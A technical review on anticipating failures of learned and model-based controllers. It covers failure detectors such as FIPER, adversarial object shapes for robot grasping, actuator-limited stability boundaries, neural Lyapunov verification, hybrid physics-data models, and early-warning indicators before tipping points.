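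The other signal measures how undecided the controller is. At each decision, FIPER draws many possible movement sequences from the controller and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they scatter over different values. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may propose two very different paths, each precise. The variance is then large, but the entropy stays fairly low because the proposals form two tight groups.

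FIPER adds up each signal over a short sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. To set a threshold, an engineer can record the highest value of the sum in each of several successful runs and choose a level that only a small share of these values exceed. This method, called conformal prediction, limits the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run under the same conditions. Römer and colleagues recorded only ten runs for each task on a real robot. A new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten earlier values, so ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate much below 9 per cent. The method also does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

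Across three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, the best setting caught 91 per cent of failures but also raised an alarm in 35 per cent of successful runs. Its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs averaged 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the best of four existing methods. This setting used a separate threshold for each moment of the run, which the guarantee does not cover, because each step adds another chance for the signal to cross its threshold. A setting covered by the guarantee caught 72 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 16 per cent of successful runs. The researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that did best on these same five tasks, so performance on a new task may be lower.

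How useful such an alarm is depends on how often the controller fails. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the more sensitive setting would catch about 46 of them and raise about 330 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. The stricter setting would catch 36 failures and raise about 150 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in five would be genuine. Operators who have to respond to every alarm may start to ignore them.

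Other detectors use different symptoms. Agia compares the overlapping parts of successive movement plans, on the theory that a failing controller's plans keep changing, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) monitors controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For each sensor, it calculates only the average of recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to earlier ones, then compares these two numbers with those from normal operation. An earlier detector calculated 794 such features. On standard tests, DEEDEE was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and needed about 600 times less computation. It detects changes in the sensors or the plant, such as added noise or different gravity, but does not try to determine whether the controller can cope with them.

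### Unfamiliar and dangerous conditions

A pure novelty detector reacts only to unfamiliar observations, so it is wrong wherever the training regime and the operating envelope differ. The table shows what an ideal novelty detector would do in each case.

| | Controller succeeds | Controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar conditions** | Most of the ordinary grasping trials of Majumdar and colleagues. The detector is rightly silent. | The other 35 per cent of those trials, and the ACAS Xu collisions inside the training ranges. The detector misses them. |
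| **Unfamiliar conditions** | Many of the grasps with a person close to the table. The detector gives a false alarm. | Most grasps at the changed table height. The detector is right. |

FIPER requires both signals to agree before it raises an alarm, which is meant to separate unfamiliar runs that succeed (lower left cell) from the failures on the right. Averaged over the five tasks, each signal was higher in familiar runs that failed than in unfamiliar runs that succeeded. Using the observation signal alone gave an earlier warning but reduced average accuracy from 78 to 67 per cent.

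A controller can fail on an object that looks almost the same as one it handles well. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for such objects. The program shifts a few points on the surface of a digital object, holds others in place and smooths the shape in between. It runs the unchanged controller on many such variants in simulation, keeps those that cause the most failures and alters them further. Limiting the size of the shifts can keep the variants close to the original. On a real robot, the altered shapes reduced success from 90 per cent to as little as 22.5 per cent. Further training on an altered shape raised success on it back to as much as 90 per cent.

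This kind of search shows that dangerous shapes exist close to familiar ones, but it doesn't show that a robot will often meet them. It also shows a weakness in any predictor that uses distance from the training data to estimate risk. A slightly bent plug may be very close to the original by such a distance measure and still twist in the gripper when it touches the socket.

### How much lead time an alarm gives

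An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for a person or a backup controller to prevent the failure. The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the last moment when the failure can still be prevented. Römer and colleagues instead report the time from the start of the episode to the alarm. In the failures that FIPER caught, this averaged 30 per cent of the maximum episode length for the more sensitive setting and 47 per cent for the setting with the guarantee.

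In a task with a 60-second limit, an alarm at 30 per cent of the limit comes at 18 seconds. That is 22 seconds before the failure if the robot drops a glass at 40 seconds, but 8 seconds after it if the robot drops the glass at 10 seconds. The reported figures do not distinguish these cases, because a run counts as a failure when the robot has not completed the task by the time limit. To measure the lead time, somebody would have to mark in each recording when the failure became unavoidable.

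How a detector combines its readings over time also affects its accuracy and how early it raises an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that adding up a signal from the start of the run can improve accuracy but delays the alarm. They attribute much of that accuracy to failed runs lasting longer and so reaching higher totals, which makes the alarm closer to a record of failure than a prediction. Using only the latest reading triggered the alarm slightly earlier, but also triggered it in most successful runs. A sliding window is a compromise, though it delays the response to a sudden change.

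A warning does not help if the response to it is wrong, as the loss of Air France 447 showed. If the backup response is sound, the warning must come early enough for it to work. The time needed may be a fraction of a second for a robot arm that can stop safely and much longer for an aircraft that has to regain speed.

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold (critical slowing down), but neither of FIPER's signals measures recovery speed. If the observations stay familiar and the controller's uncertainty about its actions stays low until the threshold, as might happen when a robot lifts a box that looks normal but is too heavy, FIPER would give no warning before the failure begins.

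## Physical models of the plant and stability analysis of the closed loop

None of the predictors in the previous section used equations for the plant. With such equations, an engineer can sometimes calculate where a controller will stop working without observing any failures.

### A plant with a limited actuator

Suppose that a plant has one state, x, which changes at each step according to

x → 1.2x + u.

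Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller commands u = −0.7x, but the actuator can only deliver values between −1 and 1. While x stays between −1 and 1, the command never exceeds 0.7 in magnitude, so the limit has no effect and the closed loop follows x → 0.5x. A line fitted to data from this range will recover this rule with no error.

From x = 6, the fitted rule predicts a next state of 3. The controller commands −4.2, but the actuator delivers only −1, so the true next state is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. The state then grows to 6.44 and 6.73, and never returns.

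To find the boundary, let the plant multiply its state by a growth factor a, greater than 1. At full strength, the actuator reduces a positive x only if ax − 1 is less than x, which means

x < 1/(a − 1).

For a = 1.2 the boundaries are at 5 and, by symmetry, −5. A state's distance from the boundary at 5 grows by 20 per cent per step, because 1.2x − 1 − 5 = 1.2(x − 5). A state that starts at 4 takes seven steps to return to the range where the actuator limit no longer matters. A state that starts at 6 is above 11 after ten steps.

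The controller's gain, 0.7, does not appear in the formula. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the plant near zero and gives the same boundary. Retraining or redesigning the controller could not extend the boundary, because beyond 5 even the strongest command leaves x larger than before. An actuator twice as strong would move the boundary to 10.

The formula needs two numbers that can't be read from the closed-loop data. The command never reached its limit of 1, so the limit had no effect on the data. Feedback also masks the growth factor a, as it masked the difference between two of Recht's plants. An engineer would have to take the limit from the actuator's specifications and measure a separately, for instance by adding small random pushes to the commands. The measurement has to be accurate, because the boundary falls to 4 if a is 1.25 and rises to 6.7 if a is 1.15.

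### Neural controllers as piecewise linear maps

The limited controller is already a small neural network, since

u = ReLU(1 − 0.7x) − ReLU(−1 − 0.7x) − 1.

Its two units switch on or off at x = 1.43 and x = −1.43. These points divide the states into three intervals, and on each interval the command is a straight-line function of x. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear.

Conversely, a deep ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear control law exactly, according to a result cited by Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022) in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*. Such laws arise in model predictive control, where the controller uses a model of the plant to calculate the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first one and then recalculates. If the plant and its constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic,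 an engineer can in principle compute all the pieces of the law in advance. According to Drgoňa and colleagues, the computation grows geometrically with the number of constraints, so the method suits only small systems and short horizons.

Analysing a trained network piece by piece has a similar problem. A single layer of 20 ReLU units has at most 211 pieces if the plant has two states, but up to 60,460 if it has six. Even if the closed loop is stable on every piece taken alone, a trajectory that keeps crossing between pieces can still grow.

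A network can also closely match optimal commands but fail to stabilise the plant. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to reproduce optimal commands for a simulated system that is unstable without control. A surprisingly large share of the networks failed to stabilise it despite good test accuracy. In one run, the state stayed close to the optimal path for about 15 time units before the system became unstable.

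Such networks may give a slightly wrong command at the target, so that the target is no longer a resting state. In the one-state example, a constant error of 0.05 in the command would make x settle at 0.1 instead of zero. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues removed this error by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere. They also added a linear command calculated from the plant's equations near the target. These hybrid controllers stabilised the system reliably. They rely mostly on the equations close to the target and mostly on the trained network further away.

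### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Engineers can avoid tracing trajectories through all these pieces if they find a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the one-state example, V = x² works. From x = 4, the next state is 3.8, so V falls from 16 to 14.44. From x = 6, V rises from 36 to 38.44. V falls for every nonzero state between −5 and 5, which proves that they all end up at zero. Control engineers call the target's basin of attraction its region of attraction.

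With several state variables, checking that V falls throughout a box is not enough, because a step may carry the system out of the box to a place where V rises. The usual solution is to choose a level c such that all states with V below c lie inside the checked region. A trajectory that starts in one of these states cannot leave the set, because V would have to rise. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) defines a certified region of attraction in this way. Its calculation of c also includes every state that the system could reach from the checked region in one step, because a system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the region's edge.

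A certified region is usually smaller than the true one, so a state outside it may still converge, and its edge does not predict where failure begins. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that Lyapunov functions derived by hand are often conservative and hard to construct for systems with many states. It adds a neural network to a quadratic function to obtain a more flexible shape. The one-state plant is unusual because the calculation shows what happens on both sides of the edge.

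Testing individual states cannot prove that V always falls, because there are infinitely many of them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a program can cover them all. The engineer combines the plant's equations, the controller and V into a single function,

F(x) = V(x) − V(next x),

which must be positive throughout a box, apart from a small tolerance around the target. The program first searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it replaces every nonlinear operation by straight lines that lie above and below it. For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which is exact at both ends and 0.75 too high at zero. By working backwards from the output of F to the state, the program obtains a linear function that is never greater than F in the box. The lowest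 value of a linear function on a box is at a corner, so one short calculation can clear every state in the box.

If the lowest value is not positive, the program splits the box in two and checks each half. Suppose it splits the ReLU unit's input range in the middle. Between 1 and 3 the unit is a straight line, so the error disappears, and between −1 and 1 the error shrinks to 0.5. The program continues until it has cleared every box, found a violation or run out of time.

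### What a certificate costs and assumes

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of states grows. Dividing each axis into 100 intervals gives 10,000 boxes for a plant with two states and a trillion for a plant with six. The program avoids most of this work by clearing large boxes at once, and Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. They say that older methods, which encode the whole problem as logical or algebraic constraints, typically scale poorly.

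Tighter bounds also help. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions and uses limits on how sharply the function curves. The error of such a bound shrinks with the square of a box's width instead of the width itself. If an error of 0.0001 required 10,000 intervals per axis with the looser bound, it would require about 100 with the tighter one, leaving far fewer boxes to check, though each would take slightly longer.

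Every certificate depends on the plant's equations. Li and colleagues allow those equations to include a neural network fitted to data, and the proof then applies to the fitted plant. If an engineer certifies the one-state example with a = 1.2 and the true value is 1.3, the proof for states between −5 and 5 is mathematically valid, but the real boundary is at 3.3. A state that starts at 4 moves to 4.2 and keeps growing. For the camera-guided robot arms of the previous section, an engineer would also need equations relating the scene to the image, which is probably a greater obstacle than the computing time.

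Sampling takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Drgoňa and colleagues simulate their controller from randomly drawn conditions and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the observed success rate is likely to be from the true one. If 10,000 runs all succeed, the true success rate is at least 98.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, however many states the plant has. The guarantee still allows more than one failure per hundred runs and holds only for the simulated plant and the chosen distribution of conditions.

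### Correcting physical equations with data

For many industrial processes, engineers know only some of the equations, so they use hybrid models, which combine the known equations with a correction fitted to data. How well these models extrapolate depends on the form of the correction.

*Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) compares several models of a crystalliser, a tank in which operators boil water out of a citric acid solution until crystals appear. The physical model has one equation for evaporation, which depends on the difference between the water's vapour pressure and the pressure in the tank, and one for temperature, which balances heat from steam against heat lost by evaporation. The hybrid models multiply terms in these equations by a correction factor, calculated from temperature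 and water content by either a linear function or a small neural network. In the model with the least physics, a neural network replaces the terms.

The researchers had data from seven batches, each with different starting conditions and operator actions. They held out one whole batch at a time, chose each model's settings using only the other six, and predicted the course of the held-out batch. The table gives the average errors (multiplied by 100) and, for the held-out batches, the standard deviation.

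| Model | Error in training | Error on held-out batches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equations only | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Network in place of the physical terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Polynomials inside the physical equations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

The network that replaced the physical terms fitted the training batches best by a wide margin, but it did worse than either correction on held-out batches. The linear correction performed almost equally well on training and held-out batches. Villumsen and colleagues infer that the physical equations capture the main process and that the remaining error has a similar form in every batch.

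The polynomial model shows that a hybrid can be much worse than its physical part alone. It kept the overall form of the equations but used fitted polynomials for the vapour pressure of water and the temperature of the steam. The rest of the model can amplify a small error in such a curve. More detailed physics did not guarantee an improvement either. Replacing the properties of pure water with published properties of citric acid solutions raised the training error from 2.77 to 4.82.

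The linear correction's advantage over the neural one is uncertain, because there were only seven batches and the difference between the averages is small compared with the spread. There is stronger evidence that the neural versions were erratic, because their errors varied about three to five times as much from batch to batch.

*Combining physics-based and data-driven predictions for quantitatively accurate models that extrapolate well* (Abbate, Fable and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test on DIII-D, a tokamak, or ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Operators of a new reactor will raise the plasma's electric current in stages, so at each stage they will need predictions for a higher current than in the last. To imitate this, the researchers trained neural networks on discharges below 0.9 or 1.2 million amperes and tested them on 309 discharges above 1.3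 million. Each model received the plasma's initial state and the planned settings, including heating, and predicted the next 300 milliseconds. The physical models solved equations for how heat and momentum spread through the plasma.

The physical models and the network trained below 0.9 million amperes did worse than assuming that the plasma would not change. The network trained up to 1.2 million amperes did about as well as that assumption.

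Several ways of combining physics and data failed. Adding discharges from ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, did not significantly improve the network, and neither did giving it the physical models' outputs as extra inputs. Training the network further on simulated discharges made it worse.

The method that worked chose its weights by testing extrapolation within the available data. Abbate and colleagues trained a network on discharges below 0.9 million amperes and used those between 1.0 and 1.2 million to learn how much weight to give the network and each physical model. They retrained the network on everything below 1.2 million and used the same weights above 1.3 million. In the simplest version, the network received 70 per cent of the weight and the physical models shared the rest. *Combining physics-based and data-driven models for quantitatively accurate plasma profile prediction*, the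 published article, reports an improvement of 5 to 10 per cent over either kind of model alone, while the researchers' conference summary, *Validating physics-based (ASTRA/TRANSP), data-driven (D3D+AUG), and physics+data hybrid models*, reports more than 10 per cent.

The gain is modest and depends on the second step up in current resembling the first. But it shows that a model can be useful in a combination even if it is worse than a trivial forecast by itself, provided its errors differ from those of the other models. Abbate's thesis, *AI-Based Prediction and Control of Tokamaks*, also reports a successful test on DIII-D of a controller based on this approach.

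### Fitted and model-based predictors in new conditions

When a simulation generates the data, researchers can see exactly which mechanism a fitted model has missed. *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of how much carbon plants take up by photosynthesis. The model multiplies the available sunlight by factors for carbon dioxide, leaf cover, temperature, dryness of the air and soil moisture. In extreme weather some of these factors saturate (stop changing), while sunlight and carbon dioxide still affect uptake.

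Each of the four researchers built a different emulator (a fitted model that imitates the simulation) without knowing which input was which. They scored the emulators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average. All four scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. Under a changed climate, three of the four fell below 0.6.

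Most of the emulators responded to their inputs with about the right strength except where factors saturated, so they had not learned the saturation. The rule x → 0.5x likewise misses the actuator's saturation. The best emulator under the changed climate was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose output is limited by its design rather than by what it learned from the data. Reimers and colleagues recommend choosing a network whose extrapolation matches the expected behaviour, but with only one network of each type, it is hard to be sure that this limit explains the LSTM's success.

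Video streaming allows a direct comparison between learned controllers and one that uses a model of the plant. A video player downloads a film in short chunks and chooses the picture quality of each. If it chooses too high a quality for the network's speed, the stored video runs out and playback stops. In simulations based on recorded network speeds, *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) compares RobustMPC, a model predictive controller, with three learned controllers trained on five collections of 3G recordings. The score rewards picture quality and subtracts penalties for pauses and for changes in quality. The table also includes FDASH, which follows hand-written rules.

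| Controller | Training networks | 4G | 5G | Wi-Fi | Norwegian 3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (learned) | 1.58 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.77 | −0.47 |
| Merina (learned) | 1.57 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.62 | −0.22 |
| PaMoE (learned) | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 1.14 | −0.13 |
| RobustMPC | 1.37 | 2.77 | 3.81 | 2.16 | −0.59 |
| FDASH | 1.34 | −3.82 | 4.03 | −13.48 | −4.98 |

On new recordings from the training networks, the three learned controllers performed almost identically and all beat RobustMPC. On 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi, RobustMPC beat all three, by the widest margin on 5G. RobustMPC probably did better on these networks because the relation between download speed and stored video stays the same on a faster network, so its model remained valid at speeds that were rare or absent in the learned controllers' training. On the Norwegian 3G network, the learned controllers again beat RobustMPC.

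The comparison favours RobustMPC somewhat, because the simulator calculates the amount of stored video much as the controller's model does. FDASH had the best score on 5G but by far the worst on Wi-Fi, which is a reason not to trust a controller merely because an engineer wrote it.

### When a missing mechanism takes over

The main objection to mechanistic models is that they fail when a mechanism they omit becomes important, as thin-aerofoil theory fails past the stall. In the crystalliser study, Villumsen and colleagues assumed that crystals form once the solution exceeds its saturation concentration by a fixed amount. Their predictions of when crystals would form were accurate to within ten minutes for six batches, but the seventh, which was cooler, crystallised later than predicted. Abbate and colleagues add that a physical model with wrong assumptions extrapolates no better than a purely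 empirical one if engineers merely adjust it until it fits.

The omitted mechanism may be almost invisible in the training regime. Suppose that the one-state plant really follows

x → 1.2x + 0.02x³ + u.

Between −1 and 1, the extra cubic term never exceeds 0.02 in magnitude. But at full command, the state shrinks only if 0.2x + 0.02x³ is less than 1, so the boundary is at 2.8 instead of 5. An engineer who left out the cubic term would certify a region almost twice as wide as the real one.

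One response is to certify the controller for a range of plants. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) calculate a region of attraction that holds for every parameter value within given limits, even if the parameters change during operation. They also calculate a limit on how steeply a network's commands may vary with the state. Any network within this limit stabilizes the plant in the same region, so an engineer can retrain the network within the limit without a new proof. The method assumes that the target remains a resting state for all parameter values.

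In the one-state example, the guaranteed boundary is 4 if the growth factor can lie anywhere between 1.15 and 1.25. That range is too narrow for the cubic plant, whose effective growth factor, 1.2 + 0.02x², passes 1.25 at x = 1.6. A range up to 1.36 would cover the cubic term and give a safe boundary of 2.78. A parameter range can therefore protect against a missing mechanism, but only if the engineer makes it wide enough without knowing what is missing, and only as long as the plant does not slowly drift out of it.

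Wide ranges make the guarantee more conservative. Shah and Cortés (2025) deliberately accept this in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*. They replace the nonlinear parts of a plant with uncertain quantities that cover every value those parts could take. This lets them design a controller with standard methods, but the controller must also handle many plants that do not exist.

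Engineers can also keep several rival models and compare their predictions. The linear and cubic plants are nearly identical in the training regime but have boundaries at 5 and 2.8, so an engineer who considered both would stay below 2.8 until further tests. Comparing models does not help if they all omit the same mechanism, and choosing between them requires data from the new conditions. He and Liu used a language model to write rules for switching between the five streaming controllers. Rules based only on the 3G data averaged 1.43 across all nine datasets, less than the 1.66 of RobustMPC alone. After revisions based on 16 recorded episodes from each new network, the average rose to 1.79.

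Tests closer to the boundary can provide such data. At x = 2 the linear model predicts a next state of 1.4 and the cubic model predicts 1.56. The plant recovers under either model, but the difference of 0.16 is eight times the largest difference in the training regime. At x = 2.5 the difference is 0.31. An engineer who compared each result with the linear model's prediction before testing at a larger x would have good reason to stop before x = 2.8.

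The operators of ITER, a large international fusion reactor, plan to proceed in stages like this. According to the conference summary by Abbate and colleagues, they will raise the plasma current from 0.5 to 15 million amperes over two and a half years under the 2024 research plan. As in the stall example, however, a mechanism that sets in abruptly between two stages would not show up in the earlier results.

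## Abrupt switchover: its kinds and the warning signs theory derives

An abrupt switchover is a large change in a system's long-run behaviour that follows from a small change in its conditions or state. Engineers who approach a boundary in stages want to use measurements from each stage to detect a coming switchover before starting the next. The cause of the switchover determines whether this is possible.

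### Four causes

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished three causes of sudden change in the climate: a loss of stability, random disturbance, and a condition that changes too fast. Controlled machines often have another cause, because actuators have hard limits and software switches between modes.

A resting state loses stability or disappears at a bifurcation. At a fold, a stable resting state meets an unstable one and both vanish. The aircraft in the stall example passed a fold when it lost too much airspeed. At a Hopf bifurcation, the resting state survives but becomes unstable, and the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation may start small and grow as the condition changes further, or the system may jump to a large oscillation or another distant state.

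A disturbance can also push the system across the boundary of its basin of attraction while the conditions stay the same. In the saturated loop of the previous section, the boundary is at 5, so a gust that moved the state from 0 to 6 would push the system across it.

When a condition changes too fast, the system can lose a resting state that never stops being stable. Suppose that x follows

dx/dt = 1 − (x − s)²,

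where s is an external setting. For any fixed s, x settles at s + 1 and the basin boundary is at s − 1. If s rises at a steady speed r, the gap y = x − s follows dy/dt = 1 − r − y². The state lags behind but keeps up as long as r is below 1. At r = 2 it crosses the basin boundary after 1.57 time units, when s has risen by 3.14. The same rise at a speed of 0.5 does no harm. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) uses the term critical rate for the speed at which this begins.

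The remaining cause is a non-smooth change, in which a different rule takes over at a corner in the equations. This happens, for example, when an actuator reaches its stop or an autopilot disconnects.

### Critical slowing down before a fold

The standard equation for a fold is

dX = −(X² + m)dt + noise,

where m is the slowly changing condition. For negative m there is a stable resting state at √(−m) and an unstable one at −√(−m). They meet at m = 0.

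Write y for a small deviation from the stable state. Substituting X = √(−m) + y gives −(X² + m) = −2√(−m)y − y². The last term is negligible when y is small, so

dy/dt = −ky, where k = 2√(−m).

The recovery rate k falls from 2 at m = −1 to 0.2 at m = −0.01. The time a deviation takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size therefore rises from 0.5 to 5 time units, an effect called critical slowing down.

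Slower recovery lets disturbances pile up. If the noise adds σ² to the variance in each unit of time and recovery removes 2k times the variance, the two balance when

variance = σ² / 2k.

As m goes from −1 to −0.01, the variance therefore rises tenfold. Successive measurements also become more alike. The correlation between values one time unit apart (the autocorrelation) is e⁻ᵏ, which rises from 0.14 to 0.82.

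The basin shrinks at the same time. With σ = 0.05, the typical fluctuation at m = −1 is 0.025 and the unstable state is 2 away, or 80 times as far. At m = −0.01, the typical fluctuation is 0.079 and the unstable state is 0.2 away, or about 2.5 times as far. Noise would probably push the system past the unstable state before m reached zero.

A system with many state variables has several recovery rates, and the slowest determines how close it is to losing stability. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) defines closeness to a bifurcation by this slowest rate. *Network resilience* (2020) describes how a system approaching a Hopf bifurcation recovers through oscillations that die away more and more slowly.

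*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that the variance grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance to a fold, and as one over the distance itself to a Hopf bifurcation. When three quarters of the distance is gone, the variance has doubled before a fold but quadrupled before a Hopf bifurcation, so a fold gives less early warning.

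### Warning signs in a drifting loop

In the saturated loop, the plant follows x → ax + u and the controller commands −0.7x, up to a limit of 1. Suppose that wear or a changing load slowly raises the growth factor a from 1.2 to 1.6, and that small random disturbances with variance s² act at every step. While the command stays within its limit, each step multiplies the state by a − 0.7, which is also the autocorrelation between successive states. The variance V must satisfy V = (a − 0.7)²V + s², so

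V = s² / (1 − (a − 0.7)²).

The safe boundary is still 1/(a − 1), and the loop loses stability altogether at a = 1.7.

| Growth factor a | Autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of s² | Safe boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 5.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.67 |

Both warning signs rise late. By a = 1.4 the safe boundary has halved, but the variance has grown by less than half. Most of the increase in variance comes when little of the safe region remains.

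An engineer also has to estimate the variance from a limited record. With 100 successive measurements, the typical error of the estimate is about 18 per cent at a = 1.2, so the 17 per cent rise between 1.2 and 1.3 would be hard to see. At a = 1.6 the typical error is about 44 per cent, because the slowing down that raises the variance also makes successive measurements more alike, so each one adds less information.

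Analysts usually compute variance and autocorrelation in a window that slides along the record, after removing any trend. They often summarise the result with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 if the indicator rises at every step. Masuda points out that tau has no natural threshold for an alarm and doesn't measure how far the system is from the bifurcation. Tau can also be close to 1 when only the noise is getting stronger.

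Masuda's alternative fits the rise in variance with both a straight line and the predicted curve, which goes to infinity at some future value of the condition. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better than the line at three successive values. The forecast threshold is the value at which the curve becomes infinite. Masuda tested the method on a simulated system with two stable states and a fold at 3.079, computing the variance from 100 samples at each of at most 50 values of the condition. The alarm came before the fold in all 100 runs.

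The forecasts of the threshold were only moderately accurate. In one run the alarm came at 2.702 with a forecast of 3.185, so an operator who trusted the forecast would have gone past the real fold. The forecasts were least accurate when the alarm came before 2.4, and those were far too low.

### Switchovers without a usable warning

Before a single large push, the variance and autocorrelation reflect only the ordinary disturbances, so they give no warning of it. If the ordinary disturbances in the drifting loop have a standard deviation of 0.2, the safe boundary is about 22 typical fluctuations away at a = 1.2 and under 4 away at a = 1.6. The engineer can estimate how large a push the loop would survive, but not when one will arrive.

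Slow tests also miss a critical rate. In the example with the moving setting, the system behaves the same way at every fixed s, with a recovery rate of 2. If the speed r rose gradually towards 1, recovery would slow, because the equation for the gap is the fold equation with m = r − 1. A jump from 0.5 to 2 would produce no gradual slowing to observe. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, considers it uncertain whether the usual indicators hold for this kind of switchover.

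A non-smooth fold can give no slowing, however gradually the condition changes. If a steady push d, such as a constant wind, acts on the original loop with a = 1.2, the resting state moves to 2d and the safe boundary on that side moves in to 5(1 − d). At d = 0.7 they are at 1.4 and 1.5, and at d = 0.714 they meet and vanish. Until then, small deviations from the resting state halve at every step, because the actuator's limit has no effect until the command reaches it. The stall example behaves the same way, because its lift curve rises in a straight line to a sharp peak and recovery stays just as fast up to the stall. On a wing with a rounded peak, the slope would shrink first and recovery would slow.

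Even for an ordinary fold, the warning signs may appear too late. Lohmann simulated the fold equation 10,000 times while m rose from −1 to 1 over 15 time units. The variance and autocorrelation across the simulations rose steeply only long after m had passed zero, shortly before the state diverged. At that speed, m takes 0.075 time units to go from −0.01 to 0, but a system at m = −0.01 needs 5 time units to recover from a disturbance. The system therefore has no time to develop the fluctuations that the formula for a resting system predicts.

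An operator has only one record to work from, rather than 10,000. When Lohmann estimated the indicators from individual records in a sliding window, the rise was much smaller, and removing an unknown trend within each window reduced it further. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) similarly warns that a system may show no indication before it tips when fast change and noise act together. When there is a delay between the fold and the runaway, an operator who reverses the change quickly enough may still save the system.

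### What a genuine signal leaves open

Slowing down shows that a state is becoming less stable, but not what will replace it. A climate system or a machine may have several other long-run behaviours. Lohmann cites the Greenland ice sheet, for which simulations have found four alternative states, including some in which only the north or the south has collapsed. The same signal could precede a minor rearrangement or a complete collapse.

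The signal may also be absent from the observed quantity. Slowing down affects particular combinations of the state variables, and others may hardly respond until the threshold is very close. According to Lohmann, the most obvious measure of the Atlantic overturning circulation's strength, the volume of water it transports, shows no warning before collapse in several models. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with many variables, the classical indicators may emerge only very near the bifurcation, even if the tipping mechanism is unchanged. An engineer who monitors only a robot's position might miss a loss of stability that mainly affects the joint speeds.

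Anything else that increases the fluctuations can cause a false alarm. In the drifting loop, doubling the size of the disturbances at a = 1.2 would raise the variance fourfold, almost the same increase as the drift to a = 1.6 produces. The autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases, because it would stay at 0.5 with larger disturbances but rise to 0.9 with the drift. But gusts that last longer would also raise the autocorrelation.

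Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, tested whether variance can distinguish an approaching threshold from a change in noise. In half of their simulations of six systems, a condition moved towards a threshold, and noise made the state jump back and forth between two basins before the condition reached it. In the other half, the condition stayed fixed while the noise grew and then subsided. For most of the systems, variance separated the two cases no better than chance. The test was deliberately hard and concerned jumping between basins rather than slowing down within one, but it shows that a rise in variance is weak evidence of an approaching threshold if the noise may also have changed.

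Variance can also rise when a natural oscillation changes smoothly or when the system approaches a harmless bifurcation. To establish that a signal comes from slowing down and precedes a serious change, an analyst needs a detailed model of the system's other states. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because warning signs were attractive for seeming to make such a model unnecessary. Lohmann recommends using a model to choose the quantity to monitor and accepting a signal only if data, theory and physical understanding agree.

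His argument concerns the climate, which nobody can reset and test again. Engineers can push a machine slightly, time its recovery and repeat the measurement, which makes them much less likely to mistake a change in noise for a warning sign. To learn what happens beyond the threshold, they still need either a model or an experiment that crosses it.

### Computing the thresholds of an aircraft

Engineers who know the equations can compute bifurcations without waiting for warning signs. *Modeling and Bifurcation Analysis of Longitudinal Dynamics of an Air-Breathing Hypersonic Vehicle* (Shekhawat and Sinha, 2026) describes the usual method, numerical continuation. The engineer supplies one resting state, such as level flight at a given elevator setting. The program changes the setting slightly, solves for the new resting state and repeats, tracing a curve. At a fold the curve turns back on itself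 and the program follows it, so it also finds the unstable resting states, which a simulation would normally move away from.

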